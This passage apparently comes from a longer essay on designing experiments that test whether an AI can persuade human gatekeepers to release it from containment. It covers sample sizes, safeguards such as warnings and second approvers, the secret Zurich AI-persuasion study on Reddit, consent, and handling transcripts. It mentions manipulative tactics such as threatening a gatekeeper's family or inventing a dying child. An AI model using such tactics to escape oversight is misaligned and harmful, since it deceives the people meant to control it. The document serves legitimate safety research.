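The long study would also come closer to the real frequency of attacks. In the one-hour game, a fifth of the requests are bad, and people tend to miss threats more often when threats are rare. The long study's main weakness is that some participants will drop out. If 30% did, the researchers would have to recruit about 395 people to keep 276. They should include everyone they assigned in the analysis, because people who distrust the AI may be more likely to quit.

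The ladder of models would test a series of AIs, from one several years old to the newest, with the same task, instructions and gatekeepers. If the release rate rose from 3% with the oldest model to 20% with the newest, there would be good reason to expect a higher rate with the next one. A steady rate would be reassuring, though it couldn't rule out a sudden jump with a later model.

The ladder should include several families of models. The levers study found that later training can change how persuasive a model is, so with a single family it would be hard to tell whether a difference in persuasiveness came from greater ability or from a change in training. Anyone should be able to download some of the models, so that other researchers can repeat the experiment after companies withdraw the rest.

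### Testing the safeguards

Once the basic game works, researchers can add safeguards to the frontier-model arm. They should also test each safeguard on legitimate requests, because it is easy to invent one that just makes people refuse more often.

The most useful question about warnings is how long their effect lasts. Bullée's telephone experiment was too small to answer it. A better experiment would randomly assign individual gatekeepers to get the same warning a day, a week or a month before the game. The experiment would need about 79 people per group to tell a release rate of 20% from one of 40%.

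Training can improve people's judgment without making them more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training raised analysts' d′, a measure of how well they told AI-generated images from real ones, by 0.36 (p = 0.003). They also became slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, but that change could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Spotting a fake image is very different from resisting an argument, but the same analysis would show whether training gatekeepers improves their judgment or only makes them more cautious.

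Experiments should test a second approver in two forms. In one, the second person reads the AI's argument and the first person's reasons. In the other, the second person sees only the task, the policy and the access requested. If each person alone would approve 15% of bad requests, both would approve 2.25% if their decisions were independent and 8.6% if their decisions had a correlation of 0.5. Telling those two rates apart takes about 195 pairs of approvers for each form, so this test would be more expensive than most.

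Instructing a model to keep its messages short is not enough to enforce a length limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models followed such instructions only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to bring the average down to human length. In a gatekeeper experiment, software could reject any message over the limit and make the model write a shorter one. The experiment should also vary length and delay separately, because the earlier study changed both at once.

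One experiment can test both warnings and length limits. If the researchers use separate coin tosses to decide whether each gatekeeper gets a warning and whether they get a length limit, every gatekeeper contributes to both comparisons, and the experiment needs 276 people instead of the 552 needed for two separate experiments. This works best if the warning has about the same effect with and without the limit, and checking whether it does would require a much larger sample.

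The parts of these experiments that already exist are spread across several fields:

| Part | Already used | Still to be tried |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest requests from an AI | Wachowiak and colleagues, with file access | Requests to leave containment, with people deciding |
| Skilled, well-paid human rivals | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Professional security testers seeking a release |
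| Scoring with d′ | Studies of phishing and AI-generated images | Arguments from a contained AI |
| An adviser with a controlled record | Jones and colleagues, over four questions | Several weeks of work together |
| Unannounced tests at work | Phishing exercises | An AI that converses, with each person's consent in advance |
| A second AI that warns the gatekeeper | Wachowiak and colleagues | Comparison with a second human approver |
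| Limits on length and speed | Experiments on attitudes and policy | Access decisions |

### The secret experiment on Reddit

The most realistic test of persuasion is one the participants don't know about. University of Zurich researchers ran such a test on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Swissinfo reports that the faculty's ethics committee received the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, and that it was the only one that used AI bots.

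The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice wasn't binding. The researchers didn't tell the users, the moderators or Reddit about the study, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

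The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The comments earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users give a delta to a comment that has changed their view. Another AI read users' posting histories to guess their age, race and politics. 404 Media found that the researchers had falsely told this AI in its instructions that the users had consented to take part.

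The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers replied that the topic's importance justified breaking the rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but at first defended the project as valuable and said the risks were minimal.

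Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The secrecy therefore also wasted much of the evidence, since nobody can now build on the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

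In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may study people without their consent. The risk must be no greater than in everyday life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify going without consent. The researchers must tell people what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study of a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, which in the Reddit case meant the moderators.

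The Zurich researchers had an argument for not telling individual users, who might have behaved differently if they had known, but that doesn't excuse keeping the study secret from the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in other studies and was happy to help researchers who asked first. Hurst also thought that an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

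Linch considers the study unethical too, but thinks this makes it much more realistic, because an AI that wanted to do harm wouldn't follow research ethics either. An ethical study can't let an AI threaten a gatekeeper's family or invent a dying child, so it may understate what an unscrupulous AI could achieve.

### Consent and debriefing

A gatekeeper experiment needs less deception than most research on persuasion. A real gatekeeper knows that the AI may try to mislead her, so researchers can tell participants this without spoiling the test. They have to hide only which requests are bad and, in the human arm, that the "AI" is a person. Participants can agree in advance to being misled about some details.

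The unannounced exercise needs more safeguards for participants. Both the employer and the staff's representatives should approve it, and anyone should be able to withdraw without giving a reason. Managers should never learn who released the AI, because an employee who fears for her job can't freely agree to take part. The AI should stay within agreed limits, such as a ban on appeals to illness or grief, and a person should watch the conversation and be able to stop it.

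Existing studies show how to debrief participants. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and written text, followed by a mandatory quiz. Wachowiak and colleagues let people withdraw their data after learning the study's purpose. A gatekeeper who gave in should also learn how many others did, so she doesn't think she was unusually foolish.

Participants may grow fond of an AI they work with for several weeks. The researchers should tell them at the start that the adviser is an AI and when the study will end, and should check on them a few weeks after it ends.

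### Publishing enough to check

The researchers should preregister what counts as a release, which comparison matters most and how they will count people who quit. In two of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people were less likely to drop out in the AI and control groups than in the human groups. The AI still led even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. In a containment experiment, the researchers could run the analysis twice, counting every dropout first as a refusal and then as a release, to see whether the conclusion changes.

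Researchers should keep the exact scenarios under a time-stamped embargo until the experiment ends. Otherwise, participants could look up the answers, and a developer could train a model on them.

Deciding what to do with the transcripts is harder. Keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from checking the results, but publishing hundreds of successful attempts to manipulate gatekeepers could help someone train a better manipulator. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was released with its data and analysis code but only 24 example conversations. AISI's policy ruled out sharing the rest because transcripts often contain personal details and, when labelled with their results, could be used to train persuasive models.

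As a compromise, approved researchers could read the transcripts and run their own analyses on a secure computer, without taking copies away. Some should be sceptics with no connection to the original team, who should check that each recorded release happened and that the requester kept to the rules.
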